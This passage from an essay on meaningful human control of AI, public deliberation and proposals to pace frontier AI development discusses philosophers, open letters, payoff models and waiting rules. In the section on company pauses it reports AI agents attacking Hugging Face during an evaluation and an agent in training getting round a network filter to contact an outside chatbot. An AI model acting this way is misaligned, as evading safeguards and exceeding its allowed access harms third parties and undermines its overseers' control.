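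Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a machine as part of the process through which people act. Their first condition, *tracking*, is that the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. They take the test for this from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, which asks what would have happened if things had been different. One image classifier learned to tell wolves from huskies by detecting snow, because most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background. It would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. A good record is therefore weak evidence that a system tracks the relevant reasons and facts.

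The second condition, *tracing*, requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold her to account for it. Programmers might know a weapon's limits but assume the commanders are responsible, while the commanders accept responsibility but overrate the weapon. Because no one person understands both, the weapon is outside meaningful human control, even though nobody means any harm.

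Neither condition requires anyone to act at the moment the machine does. A drunk driver may be unable to steer when he crashes, but he is responsible because he chose to drink knowing he would drive. Similarly, an owner who sets limits on Monday can be in control of what her software does in a millisecond on Thursday. The theory therefore suits fast systems much better than a rule that someone must approve every act.

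Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply their account of human control to a self-driving car. The car should obey the traffic rules set by public authorities, and sometimes the unwritten conventions of the road, but probably not a particular driver's eccentric reading of them. A car that can't deal safely with cyclists may still be under control if engineers change the road to give them separate lanes. Tracing requires someone to find out whether drivers are able and willing to take over when the car prompts them, and to design training and licences accordingly.

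The public has a say in how this car drives, because legislatures set speed limits and right-of-way rules long before anyone built it. But the theory doesn't require that. The reasons a system tracks must be human, but they needn't be the public's, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a system under meaningful human control may pursue bad goals. A commander who knowingly uses a weapon that can't comply with the laws of war is in control of it in their sense, which is part of why she is culpable.

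### From conditions to designs

Engineers need something more specific than these definitions. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, derived four properties to design for:

- the system has an explicit moral and technical domain and stays inside it;
- the people and the AI agents have compatible representations of the situation and of each other;
- each person's responsibility matches her ability and authority to control the system;
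- the AI's actions link to people who know they are responsible.

One of their test cases is software that scores job applicants from their facial expressions, words and tone of voice in video interviews. Neither the applicants nor the employer learns how it computes the scores. An employer who sets the pass mark therefore has authority over the system but little ability to judge it, which conflicts with the third property. A clear explanation of the scoring would help the employer judge the system, but applicants would still have no influence over what the software looks for.

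*Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Calvert, 2025) arranges everyone who can influence a system by how close they are to its operation. The user is at the centre, followed by designers and trainers, then government and regulators, and finally society. Society acts by putting pressure on the others, often in response to the system's performance, though Calvert deliberately leaves out the details of this process. Pressure after the event may work tolerably well for a fleet of cars, because regulators can order changes to the whole fleet after one crash. It works badly if, in its first weekend, a system makes the decisions that the public would have wanted to discuss beforehand.

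Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, deal more directly with speed. They imagine an AI secretary that handles dozens of messages an hour for the head of a research group. Checking each message would defeat the purpose of having the secretary, so the head writes a *normative agenda* beforehand, which sets out the secretary's purposes, what it may do, which considerations matter and when it has to ask her. Afterwards she looks for patterns and revises the agenda. For example, she might find that most of the meetings the secretary declined that week were with students, even though it had a good reason for declining each one.

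Baum and colleagues think she owes the students an answer even if she did nothing wrong, because she had the opportunity to take precautions. They call this *strict moral answerability* and distinguish it from blame, since a good answer may show that she isn't to blame.

### Whose reasons should a system track?

Veluwenkamp (2022) points out that "reasons" can mean either motives or good reasons. Somebody who wrongly expects rain has a motive for taking an umbrella to work but no good reason to. He argues that systems should track people's good reasons, because a system that tracked their motives would also act on their mistakes.

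It may be unclear whose reasons these are, because many good reasons belong to nobody in particular. If a car should brake because braking prevents suffering, that is equally a reason for the driver, the designer and a passer-by. Knowing that the car responds to this reason therefore doesn't tell us which of them is responsible for the car. On some moral theories, such as classical utilitarianism, all moral reasons are like this. Veluwenkamp prefers to use tracing alone to settle who is responsible, and to use tracking only to require that the system respond to the right reasons and facts.

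Baum and colleagues reply that people can have reasons because of their roles. The head of the research group has a duty to her students because she is their supervisor, so an agenda that includes this duty contains *her* reasons. This identifies who has to answer, but only when someone holds such a role.

Neither solution gives the public a choice. A system could respond to every good reason the public has without giving the public any part in the decision. A system that follows the reasons that come with its owner's role takes account of the public only as far as that role requires the owner to. *Human-controllable AI* allows that the human will behind a system may be a legislator's as well as a designer's. A system that tracked a legislature's reasons would carry out a public decision, as the self-driving car does, but only if the legislature had already made one.

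### A weekend at a research fund

Suppose a country spends €1 billion a year on dementia research, half on drugs to prevent the disease and half on better care for people who already have it. A private fund supplies €300 million of each half in return for a share of any profits. The fund's owner instructs an AI system to allocate its money for the highest return over 15 years, while obeying the law and refusing any project that exploits patients. In one weekend the system reads 5,000 proposals, concludes that drugs will pay better and commits all €600 million to them. The country now spends €800 million on drugs and €200 million on care.

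The care laboratories can survive on their reserves for a year. After that their staff will leave, and building a new team takes five years. Parliament next reviews research priorities in two years, so the deliberation time is a year longer than the reversal window. In the first year, €300 million of public money would keep the laboratories open, but by the time parliament meets, the same sum could only begin to rebuild them.

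The system still passes both tests for meaningful human control. If the owner had cared more about present patients, the system would have funded more care, and if the drug trials had gone badly, it would have moved money out of them. An engineer understands how it works and accepts that people may hold her to account. But nobody outside the fund chose whether the country should concentrate on relieving dementia now or preventing it later.

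That control is worth having because when a patient's family loses the research, they have people to question. They can ask the owner why she wanted the highest return, and she can't blame the software. If the system misread the proposals, the engineer has to explain how.

But being responsible for an act is different from choosing the direction of research. The people who choose the direction are those whose decision could have changed it, and parliament was not among them, however well the owner answers for what she did. If a public research council ran the same software with the same engineer, under instructions that parliament had debated, voters would have chosen the direction indirectly, even though the software was no better controlled.

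Baum and colleagues acknowledge part of this limit. They say that people affected by a system need recognised standing and resources to contest what it does, and that institutions outside the framework must provide these. Their account of responsibility also covers only a single human principal, so it would need further work to cover the research council.

### Society in the loop

The computer scientist Iyad Rahwan proposed a remedy in *Society-in-the-Loop* (2018). One supervisor may be enough for a system with a narrow task, but a system with broad effects has to balance competing values and the interests of different people. Rahwan wants the people affected to negotiate these trade-offs and then monitor whether the system keeps to what they agreed. He describes this as a human in the loop plus a social contract. In the dementia case, parliament might apply prior authorisation on a national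 scale by ruling that neither kind of research may fall below 35% of the total, and the fund's software would pick projects within that limit.

It is hard to find out what society wants, though. Rahwan and his colleagues built the Moral Machine, a website that asked visitors whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. They collected about 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories, and visitors tended to spare the young rather than the old. In 2017, however, an ethics commission appointed by the German government ruled out any distinction by age. Neither the visitors' preference nor the commission's rule is clearly society's decision, because the visitors chose to take part and the commission's members were unelected.

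A parliament has a better claim to speak for society, but it is slow. Some people hope AI representatives could negotiate for the public quickly enough. Rahwan's proposal mostly shows where a public decision should enter the process, and some institution still has to make that decision.

### Rule by algorithm

The legal philosopher John Danaher is more pessimistic. In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), he starts from the idea that public decisions are legitimate partly because people can take part in them and understand them. Algorithms may make better decisions than people, but by methods people can't follow. Public bodies would then have good reason to rely on them, and citizens would take part less and understand less, so the threat grows as the algorithms improve. Danaher adapted this argument from one against rule by experts. He doubts that people will give up the benefits of such systems,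 and he doubts that human review or enhancing people's abilities would do enough to restore the public's part in the decisions.

The fund could publish a page of reasons for each of its 5,000 decisions. Reading them at two minutes a page would take about four working weeks, and the reader might still miss the shift away from care. Baum and colleagues similarly reject oversight that produces a million justifications no human can read. But members of parliament could learn most of what they needed to know from a single line reporting that care research had fallen from €500 million to €200 million. They can debate that change without understanding the software, so Danaher may be too pessimistic about broad directions, even if he is right about individual decisions.

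Danaher's argument also concerns *public* decisions, but the fund is private, so anyone who objects to what the fund did needs an argument against private power as well.

### Is unchecked power wrong if somebody uses it well?

In *Republicanism* (1997), the political philosopher Philip Pettit argues that people are unfree if someone else can interfere in their choices at will, even if that person never does. A slave with a kind master may do as he likes, but only because the master lets him. In *On the People's Terms* (2012), Pettit adds that a government avoids dominating its citizens only if they share equally in controlling it. By analogy, the fund's owner may be wise and generous, but researchers and patients depend on her remaining so.

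The argument doesn't fit the fund perfectly. Refusing to pay for something isn't usually interference, and a passerby who stops giving money to a busker doesn't dominate him. Pettit has argued that markets can be compatible with freedom in his sense, within legal limits. His objection becomes more persuasive as the fund's share of research funding grows, because researchers with no other source of money will choose projects that please the fund.

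A donor run by people who decide slowly can have this effect too. In a memo that became public in 2008, Arata Kochi, head of the World Health Organization's malaria programme, complained that the Gates Foundation's dominance of malaria research risked stifling the diversity of scientists' views. The foundation could answer that its money had also achieved a lot against malaria.

Some philosophers would consider that answer sufficient. Richard Arneson argues in *Democracy Is Not Intrinsically Just* (2004) that a vote is a form of power over other people, and that nobody has a right to such power unless the arrangement produces better results than the alternatives. On his view, if the fund's weekend brings a preventive drug ten years sooner, the public has lost nothing that matters. Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer make the related objection to Pettit that a person's freedom depends on how likely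 others are to interfere. Pettit replies that a slave could then make himself freer by flattering his master.

Arneson's view is most convincing when people agree on what a good result is. Few patients want a vote on which of two vaccine doses works better. But people disagree about how to weigh relief for present patients against fewer cases in the future, and nobody can tell from the results who was right until somebody has chosen a weighting. Arneson could reply that there is a correct weighting and that voters may get it wrong. That is possible, but an owner who told her software to maximise returns wasn't trying to find the correct weighting. Even someone who cares only about results has a reason to want a check on the owner, because the next one may be worse.

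### Firms and markets have always done this

Nobody voted for the smartphone, and drug companies have long decided which diseases to work on. Legislatures broadly permit such decisions through property and company law, and customers can refuse to buy. If the fund has wronged the public, it may seem that every large investor wrongs it too.

Most don't, because they are too small to set a direction. Suppose the fund had supplied 2% of the country's dementia research money, split equally. Moving all of it to drugs would have changed the national balance from 50:50 to 51:49, and a charity could have made up the missing €10 million. In an ordinary market, many separate judgements set the direction, and other people have time to respond to each one.

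Widespread use of the same AI model can remove that variety, even without a dominant company. Thirty funds with 2% each supply 60% of the money. If they judge independently, some will favour drugs and others care. If they all use the same model with similar instructions, they may all move to drugs, making the balance 80:20 again. Each fund's system would still track its own owner's reasons and trace back to its own engineer, and no fund would be large enough to raise competition concerns.

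Fast decisions leave no time to respond. A human committee that moved €30 million a year from care to drugs would have reduced care research only from €500 million to €440 million by the time parliament met. Legislatures have often regulated companies very late and still had meaningful choices left. The US Congress first regulated railway rates nationally in 1887, more than fifty years after the first American railways opened, and it could still change what the companies charged.

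However, speed and scale don't determine whether the public was entitled to decide how the fund spent its €600 million. Anyone who thinks a single funder shouldn't steer a country's research has the same reason to object to a slow committee as to fast software. Making the software wait two years would give the public a say only if parliament also put dementia research on its agenda and was willing to choose.

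## Can consequential decisions be slowed, and who gains from delay?

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to greet another tree, even as two hobbits try to hurry him before an army cuts down his forest. By September 2026, Amodei wanted to slow AI developers, including his own company, as well as speed up institutions. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI Futures Project, defines this *pacing* as moderating when developers build AI above a given level of capability. Other proposals would delay particular decisions without slowing AI overall.

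### Four requests to slow AI development

In March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published an open letter asking every AI laboratory to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Developers and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety rules, and governments would impose the pause if companies did not agree to it. More than 30,000 people signed, but no leading developer stopped. Elon Musk signed in the same month he incorporated his AI company, xAI.

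Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a pause in 2023 made little sense because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. The models of that year were too weak to deceive people or carry out cyberattacks to any significant degree. Studying them to prevent such behaviour would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at almost every mental task. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build it safely and controllably, and the public strongly supported building it. Over 50,000 people had signed the call, according to AI Safety Newsletter.

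More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter of July 2026, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). They wrote that society "may need the option to buy time" (text reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*) and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing. Fortune (2026) called the wording of that request careful and slightly vague.

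Amodei went further that September because AI had begun to speed up its own development and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the internet with a *botnet*, a network of hijacked computers. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that democratic countries then agree on limits, and that those countries finally seek an agreement with authoritarian ones.

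| Proposal | Request | Addressed to | What would end the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 | AI laboratories, then governments | The clock, after at least six months |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Ban the development of superintelligence | Nobody in particular | Scientific consensus on safety and strong public support |
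| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | Develop the tools to slow AI | The US government | Not applicable, since the signatories did not ask for a delay yet |
| *We Must Pace the Frontier*, September 2026 | Slow improvements so that safety work can keep up | AI companies, then governments | No date; outside evaluators confirm that companies have taken enough time |

A six-month delay has a clear end, but it may run out before anyone has written the safety rules. Delaying until a condition is met, such as scientific consensus, avoids that problem but gives power to whoever decides whether the condition has been met. Only the 2025 statement makes public support a condition for going ahead, though Amodei hopes that pacing will leave more time for public deliberation.

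The July letter is the easiest to defend because its signatories wanted society to have the option of restraining AI, which it might never use. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* argues for having that option. Some people accept that in some realistic scenarios humanity survives only by restraining AI, but still oppose restraint. The essay argues that in those scenarios, their position amounts to "our plan is to die".

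### Pauses that companies chose

Anthropic once pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped that pledge in February 2026, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. That would leave the company free to continue in a close race, when it would be most tempted to hurry.

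OpenAI paused training twice. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that in August, after the attack on Hugging Face, the company suspended part of its training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August. It began releasing its GPT-6 Astra model six days later. On 20 September, an agent in training got round a network filter and questioned an outside chatbot. *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, 2026) reports that OpenAI then paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. On 30 September, Google announced a new model, according to *Google announces Gemini 4 Argon as its new frontier model* (9to5Google, 2026).

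In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, the company's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman say the September pause had "a real competitive cost". They complain that they make such decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards.

OpenAI's pauses show that a company can stop quickly without a law requiring it to. They are much weaker evidence that anyone else can make a company stop, because OpenAI chose what to pause and when to resume.

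Anthropic also slowed its model development that autumn. According to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*, the company has postponed the first stage of training its next model by six weeks, to January 2027, and has given six METR researchers employee-like access since mid-October. Digi24's *Fondatorul Anthropic vrea o lege care să limiteze capacitatea modelelor avansate* adds that Anthropic has moved staff to safety and security work and plans to move 100 more. But Punto Informatico notes that Anthropic, like its competitors, had kept announcing more powerful models since Amodei's September essay.

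Musk expects research to continue at the same speed but thinks companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding them would protect people from some misuse, but it would not have protected Hugging Face, because OpenAI's agents attacked it during an internal evaluation.

### Why no company wants to slow down alone

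Suppose two companies, A and B, each choose to pace or race. The numbers are invented, and higher numbers are better for the company.

| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A paces | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| A races | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

Racing gets A 4 instead of 3 if B paces, and 1 instead of 0 if B races, so A does better by racing either way. B reasons in the same way, so in this *prisoner's dilemma* both race and get 1, although both would prefer to pace and get 3.

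Even if A knows for certain that B is pacing, A still gains by racing, so verification alone doesn't solve the problem. But inspectors make penalties possible. If they catch a cheat with probability q and a law then imposes a penalty F, pacing becomes the better choice once q × F is greater than 1. If they catch half of all cheats, the penalty has to exceed 2.

Companies could also punish one another by going back to racing. Treat the numbers as monthly payoffs. A cheat gets 4 instead of 3 until the other company notices, after which both race and get 1. If the race has T months left and cheating takes d months to discover, cheating pays when

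4d + (T − d) > 3T, or d > 2T/3.

With two years left, a company gains only if it can hide its cheating for more than 16 months. If AI advances so quickly that only three months are left, the company gains by hiding it for just over two months. So the faster AI advances, the sooner inspectors have to notice cheating. Even these figures are optimistic, because a company that gained a decisive lead before anyone noticed could ignore the punishment.

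Evaluators inside a company could make detection time much shorter, since they might notice a secret training run within days. Amodei calls placing them there the key step for verifying any commitment. However, Mowshowitz complains in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the laboratories have not given evaluators the full access they were promised, partly to protect the laboratories' intellectual property.

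The payoffs are also in dispute. If A would probably lose control of a model it built in haste, racing against a cautious rival might be worth 2 instead of 4. Each company would then want to do whatever the other did, whether pacing or racing. Verification alone could be enough, because each company would only need to be sure that the other was pacing. OpenAI's complaint about not knowing its rivals' standards fits this version. President Trump's view is closer to the original table. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* that Trump told journalists that whoever wins with AI wins.

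### Governments in the race

*Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that Trump's allies called the companies' warnings overblown or self-serving, and that Congress was divided. *US opposes globalist regulation of AI* (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026) quotes Trump as telling Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November that the United States opposed "globalist regulation" of AI. In Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry*, the quoted phrase is "robust regulation", which is considerably broader.

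His administration has nevertheless slowed particular companies and countries. Fortune reports that, besides the suspension of Anthropic's models, officials made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers. Days before the Shenzhen speech, the Commerce Department issued a rule requiring data centres in five countries to get a licence before giving Chinese customers access to advanced chips. So the United States already has ways to slow AI, and the executive decides when to use them.

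China's government has reason to distrust pacing. Amodei wants to keep advanced chips from China so that it can't overtake American companies while they slow down, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, which called his proposal an attempt to uphold "Washington's monopolistic hegemony". In the payoff table, both players get 3 from pacing, but a country that expects the agreement to keep it in second place would value pacing at less than 3. The American and Chinese governments agreed in September to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026).

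### A waiting period for each new model

Noahpinion's *Should we pace AI self-improvement* calls using AI to design better AI the biggest question in the debate about pacing. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls for a law to limit this use but considers stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), Amodei suggests that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successors. Anthropic already makes itself wait 14 days.

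If a company needs c days to build each model with help from the previous one, and must then wait w days, it can build at most 365/(c + w) generations a year.

| Days to build each generation | Generations a year with no wait | With 14 days | With 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 6.1 | 4.9 | 2.4 |
| 10 | 36.5 | 15.2 | 3.7 |
| 1 | 365 | 24.3 | 4.0 |

A 90-day wait limits a company to about four generations a year, however quickly its models can build new ones. The 14-day wait would allow 24. But neither wait limits how much each generation can improve on the last, and researchers could keep using the previous model during the wait. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a safety charity, said the proposed waits would still let progress "dramatically accelerat[e]" from its present rate.

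OpenAI prefers limits on capability. Developers would pass each threshold only after showing that their safeguards were good enough and, at the first threshold, that people could still monitor the model. OpenAI would measure progress partly by *perplexity*, which is lower the better a model predicts the next piece of text. Like the EU's computing threshold, a limit based on perplexity may go out of date. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) traces the proposal to an essay a week earlier by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. OpenAI also writes that society must decide how far AI should surpass people, but does not explain how society would decide.

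Ninety days is long enough for specialists to learn a good deal, since METR's investigation of Anthropic took 78 days, but legislators would need to have the question on their agenda already. The time is worth little unless somebody uses it. Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier* lists possible uses, including better methods for understanding what happens inside a model, practice for independent auditors and preparation for biological attacks.

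### Waiting rules already in law

American companies already observe a similar wait before large mergers. Since 1976, they have had to notify the government and wait 30 days, or longer if officials ask for more information. Officials who still object must go to court. Congress required the wait to avoid a repeat of the El Paso Natural Gas case. El Paso bought a smaller pipeline company in 1957 and did not give it up until 1974, ten years after the Supreme Court ruled against the purchase.

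The power to extend a wait may matter more than its length. In September 1960, a drug company applied to sell thalidomide in the United States. By law, it could start selling after 60 days unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected. Frances Kelsey, the FDA official reviewing the application, repeatedly found the evidence incomplete, which restarted the 60 days each time. In November 1961, doctors in Germany linked the drug to severe birth defects, which affected more than 10,000 children worldwide but only a few in the United States. A strict 60-day limit would have expired a year before that discovery. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a critical news post, Amodei would also let a qualified agency extend his waiting period.

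A *cooling-off period* lets an act take effect but gives people more time to reverse it. Shoppers in the EU can cancel most online purchases within 14 days without giving a reason, and they have up to a year more if the seller didn't tell them about this right. This costs a shoe seller very little, but a cooling-off period would be useless for a secret that somebody had already published, because publication can't be undone.

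Constitutional amendments have the longest waits. Sweden's parliament must normally pass an amendment twice in identical words, with a general election in between, so voters who dislike it can elect people who will stop it. Finland has a similar rule, but its parliament can declare an amendment urgent by five-sixths of the votes cast and skip the election. It did this in 2018 to allow new surveillance laws. The exception is difficult to abuse because the government normally needs the opposition's votes to use it.

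*Staged deployment* gives people evidence as well as time. A company releases a system to a few users, looks for problems and then widens access. OpenAI did this in 2019 with GPT-2, publishing larger versions over nine months because it feared that people would use the model for disinformation. Two researchers released their own copy of the largest version in August, three months before OpenAI published the original. They built it with about $50,000 of computing. A company can therefore delay access to a capability only until somebody else develops it. Small trials can also miss problems that appear only when many systems interact, as happened with Spain's power plants.

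### Which decisions should wait?

In money terms, waiting is worthwhile when

w × D < p × H

where w is the cost of each day's delay, D is the number of days, p is the chance that people would reverse the act after deliberating, and H is the cost of reversing it. In the example of the 400 electricity contracts, suppose the gas suppliers' discount was worth €1 million a day. Waiting 21 days for the legislature would have cost €21 million. With the fee rising by €20,000 a day, cancelling everything would have cost €168 million. Waiting would therefore have paid if the chance that the legislature would cancel was above 12.5%. If people also value making the decision themselves, it would pay at a lower chance.

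Shooting down a missile is a very poor candidate for a compulsory wait, but publishing a model's *weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model, is a good one because anyone can copy published weights and nobody can take them back. A company that keeps a model on its own computers can withdraw it, so a staged release is often enough.

Someone still has to choose which decisions to slow. A company will be inclined to call its own acts reversible, and the executive branch of a government will be inclined to call its own urgent. Merger law mostly avoids this problem by selecting deals by size, though companies can structure deals to stay below the limit. In Denmark, a third of the members of parliament can demand a referendum on most kinds of bill that the majority has just passed. This delays the bill, but the minority needs the voters' support to defeat it. In 1963 the opposition demanded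 referendums on four land-use laws, and voters rejected all four.

### The long reflection

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a much longer delay in *The Precipice* (2020). Humanity would first make itself safe from extinction and other permanent disasters. It would then enter a *long reflection*, in which people discuss what kind of future is best before they do anything irreversible about it. Ordinary life would go on, and people could still make reversible changes. William MacAskill describes the same idea in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), though he doubts it will happen and would settle for a world that comes close.

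Ord thinks humanity would lose little by taking its time. Some galaxies move permanently out of reach as the universe expands, but he estimates that each year's loss is less than a billionth of the galaxies people could ever reach. Even a small chance of choosing a better future would be worth far more than that.

The economist Robin Hanson attacked the proposal in *'Long Reflection' Is Crazy Bad Idea* (2021). He argues that irreversible change mostly comes from many small choices that add up, rather than from one big decision. Cars replaced horses without any parliament voting for it, for example, and no country could now easily go back. Preventing such changes would require a very powerful global government to regulate small choices all over the world. That government might govern badly or refuse to end the reflection, and it would have no rivals to replace it.

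MacAskill accepts part of this. He describes a *lock-in paradox*, in which people may have to make some institutions permanent to stop anyone from locking in everything else. A less ambitious version would postpone only a few identifiable acts, such as claiming other solar systems or giving an AI system unchangeable values.

Governments did something like this in Antarctica without a world government. A 1959 treaty put seven countries' territorial claims on hold. The claims remain unsettled, and scientists work there in the meantime. Antarctica was an easy case, though, because nobody could make much money from its land. Hanson's objection is therefore strong against a general freeze but much weaker against a short list, provided governments agree on the list before anyone profits from what is on it.

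### What a year of delay costs

In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated that, on his most conservative assumptions, humanity loses about 100 trillion potential lives for each second it delays settling space. He still concluded that anyone who wants as much happiness in the world as possible should put reducing the risk of extinction ahead of speed. The galaxies will last for billions of years, and one percent of a billion years is ten million, so reducing that risk by a single percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

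Bostrom (2026) reached a different answer in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, where he counted only people who are already alive. They have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence cured ageing, he estimates, they might live for about 1,400. Building it would lengthen the average life if

(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40

where p is the probability that it kills everyone. This holds for any p below about 97%. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an illness that will otherwise be fatal.

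He concludes that some delay lengthens lives if it makes the technology safer. In many of his models, the best plan is to move quickly until the system is nearly ready, then pause briefly before full deployment, when developers can test the actual system. He also warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good.

A simpler calculation shows why people would disagree about how long to pause. Suppose the risk is 20% and the chance of success is 80%. Someone with a probability m of dying within the year gains from a year's delay only if it lowers the risk by more than about 80% × m. An 85-year-old has roughly a one-in-ten chance of dying that year, so the risk would have to fall by about 8 percentage points. For a 20-year-old with a one-in-a-thousand chance, a fall of about 0.08 points is enough. Older people would therefore want to move faster than younger people, and experts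 can't settle that conflict for them.

All of this depends on the 1,400-year figure, which is speculative. A patient can also refuse surgery, whereas a company that builds superintelligence takes the risk for everybody. But people die waiting for technology. In October 1988, AIDS activists surrounded the FDA's headquarters because they thought slow drug approvals were killing them. The agency adopted faster rules in 1992. Patients can organise when delay harms them, but the children whom Kelsey's delay protected from thalidomide could not have campaigned for it.

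### Who gains from the wait?

Sceptics suspect that the companies asking for a slowdown stand to gain from it. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* describes the view that such warnings are a business strategy. Amodei writes that coordinated pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States’ lead in AI".

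Which company gains depends on the kind of delay. If one company is six months ahead of another and both must wait 90 days after each new model, the leader stays ahead. If neither may pass a capability threshold until it has proved its safeguards, the leader has to stop there while the other catches up, unless the leader designs the test and can pass it sooner. Small companies may lose under either rule if compliance requires a large legal department. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, makes that complaint about Amodei's proposals in the Freedom Bunker post.

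Critics quoted by Common Dreams doubt that Anthropic wants to slow down at all. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a policy institute, said the company had supported only one federal bill, an industry draft that would override certain state laws and restrict the government's power to block dangerous models. Amodei now opposes broadly overriding state laws and promises to campaign for his own proposals. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project fear that companies would carry on dangerously "with a stamp of approval". The bills that Anthropic's lobbyists support in the new Congress will be better evidence of the company's intentions than another essay.

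Delay also gives power to anyone who can prolong it. The US House of Representatives passed a bill against lynching in January 1922, but a minority of senators, mostly from the South, blocked it by refusing to end the debate. No federal law against lynching took effect until March 2022. The superintelligence statement could have the same weakness, since a few scientists might deny that a "broad" consensus existed. It is safer to give a minority a fixed delay, after which the majority can act. Britain's House of Lords can hold up most bills for about a year, but then the elected House of Commons can pass them without its consent.

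Whoever drafts a waiting rule must also decide what happens if nobody acts before time runs out. Under American merger rules, the companies may go ahead. Under a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, developers would have to pause advanced AI until comprehensive federal regulations were in place, so a deadlock in Washington, which now lets development continue, would prolong the pause. Congress has reversed such a default before. In 1962, after the thalidomide disaster, it ended the automatic approval of new drugs, and companies have since had to wait for FDA approval.

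## Can public deliberation be made fast enough instead?

A waiting rule holds machines back until people are ready. The opposite remedy is to shorten deliberation and let the machines run at full speed. In the hypothetical case of the 400 electricity contracts, a legislature that could decide within the 12.5-day reversal window would have kept the whole choice without anyone delaying a contract.

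AI might save time by helping people deliberate, by preparing drafts and analysis for legislatures and agencies, or by estimating what people would approve and acting for them. Each option could save more time than the one before, but it also carries a greater risk that the people entitled to make the decision no longer make it.

### The Habermas Machine

In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested an AI mediator that collects each group member's views privately and drafts a statement they might all endorse. They named it the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that people will reach agreement if they reason together under ideal conditions.

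A group of about five people in the UK spent 15 minutes on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each person took five minutes to write an opinion. One language model drafted many statements from these opinions, and a second predicted how each member would rank them. The software counted the predicted rankings like ballots and showed the group the leading drafts. The members then ranked these drafts themselves, criticised the winner in writing and received revised versions.

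In all, 5,734 people took part. In 75 of the groups, the researchers randomly chose one member to write statements that would be compared with the machine's, and paid a bonus for each one the others preferred. The others chose the machine's statement 56% of the time. That is a modest advantage over amateur writers, and a professional mediator might have done better.

Members of each group also moved closer to agreement. The gap between the shares of members on each side of a question widened by about eight percentage points, leaving groups less evenly split. The gap did not change in groups whose members only read and rated one another's opinions. However, an exploratory analysis found similar movement where the human mediator's statement had won, so the change may be due to mediation rather than AI.

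The machine wrote its statements in seconds, while the human mediators took several minutes. A group of five still needs about an hour for three questions, so this saves little time. The researchers also ran a virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people chosen to resemble the UK population. It covered nine questions in three weekly one-hour sessions. It was quick partly because it left out the expert testimony and fact-finding that real assemblies include. The machine can't check facts either, so if the members are badly informed, its statement may be too.

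### From five people to a city

The larger gain would come from including more people in the same time. A later essay on the Habermas Machine, *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation*, imagines 1,000 residents at 100 virtual tables of ten. The machine finds a common statement at each table, then among ten tables at a time, then among the ten clusters. If every round took 15 minutes, n people would need

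15 × log₁₀ n

minutes, or 45 minutes for a thousand people and an hour and a half for a million.

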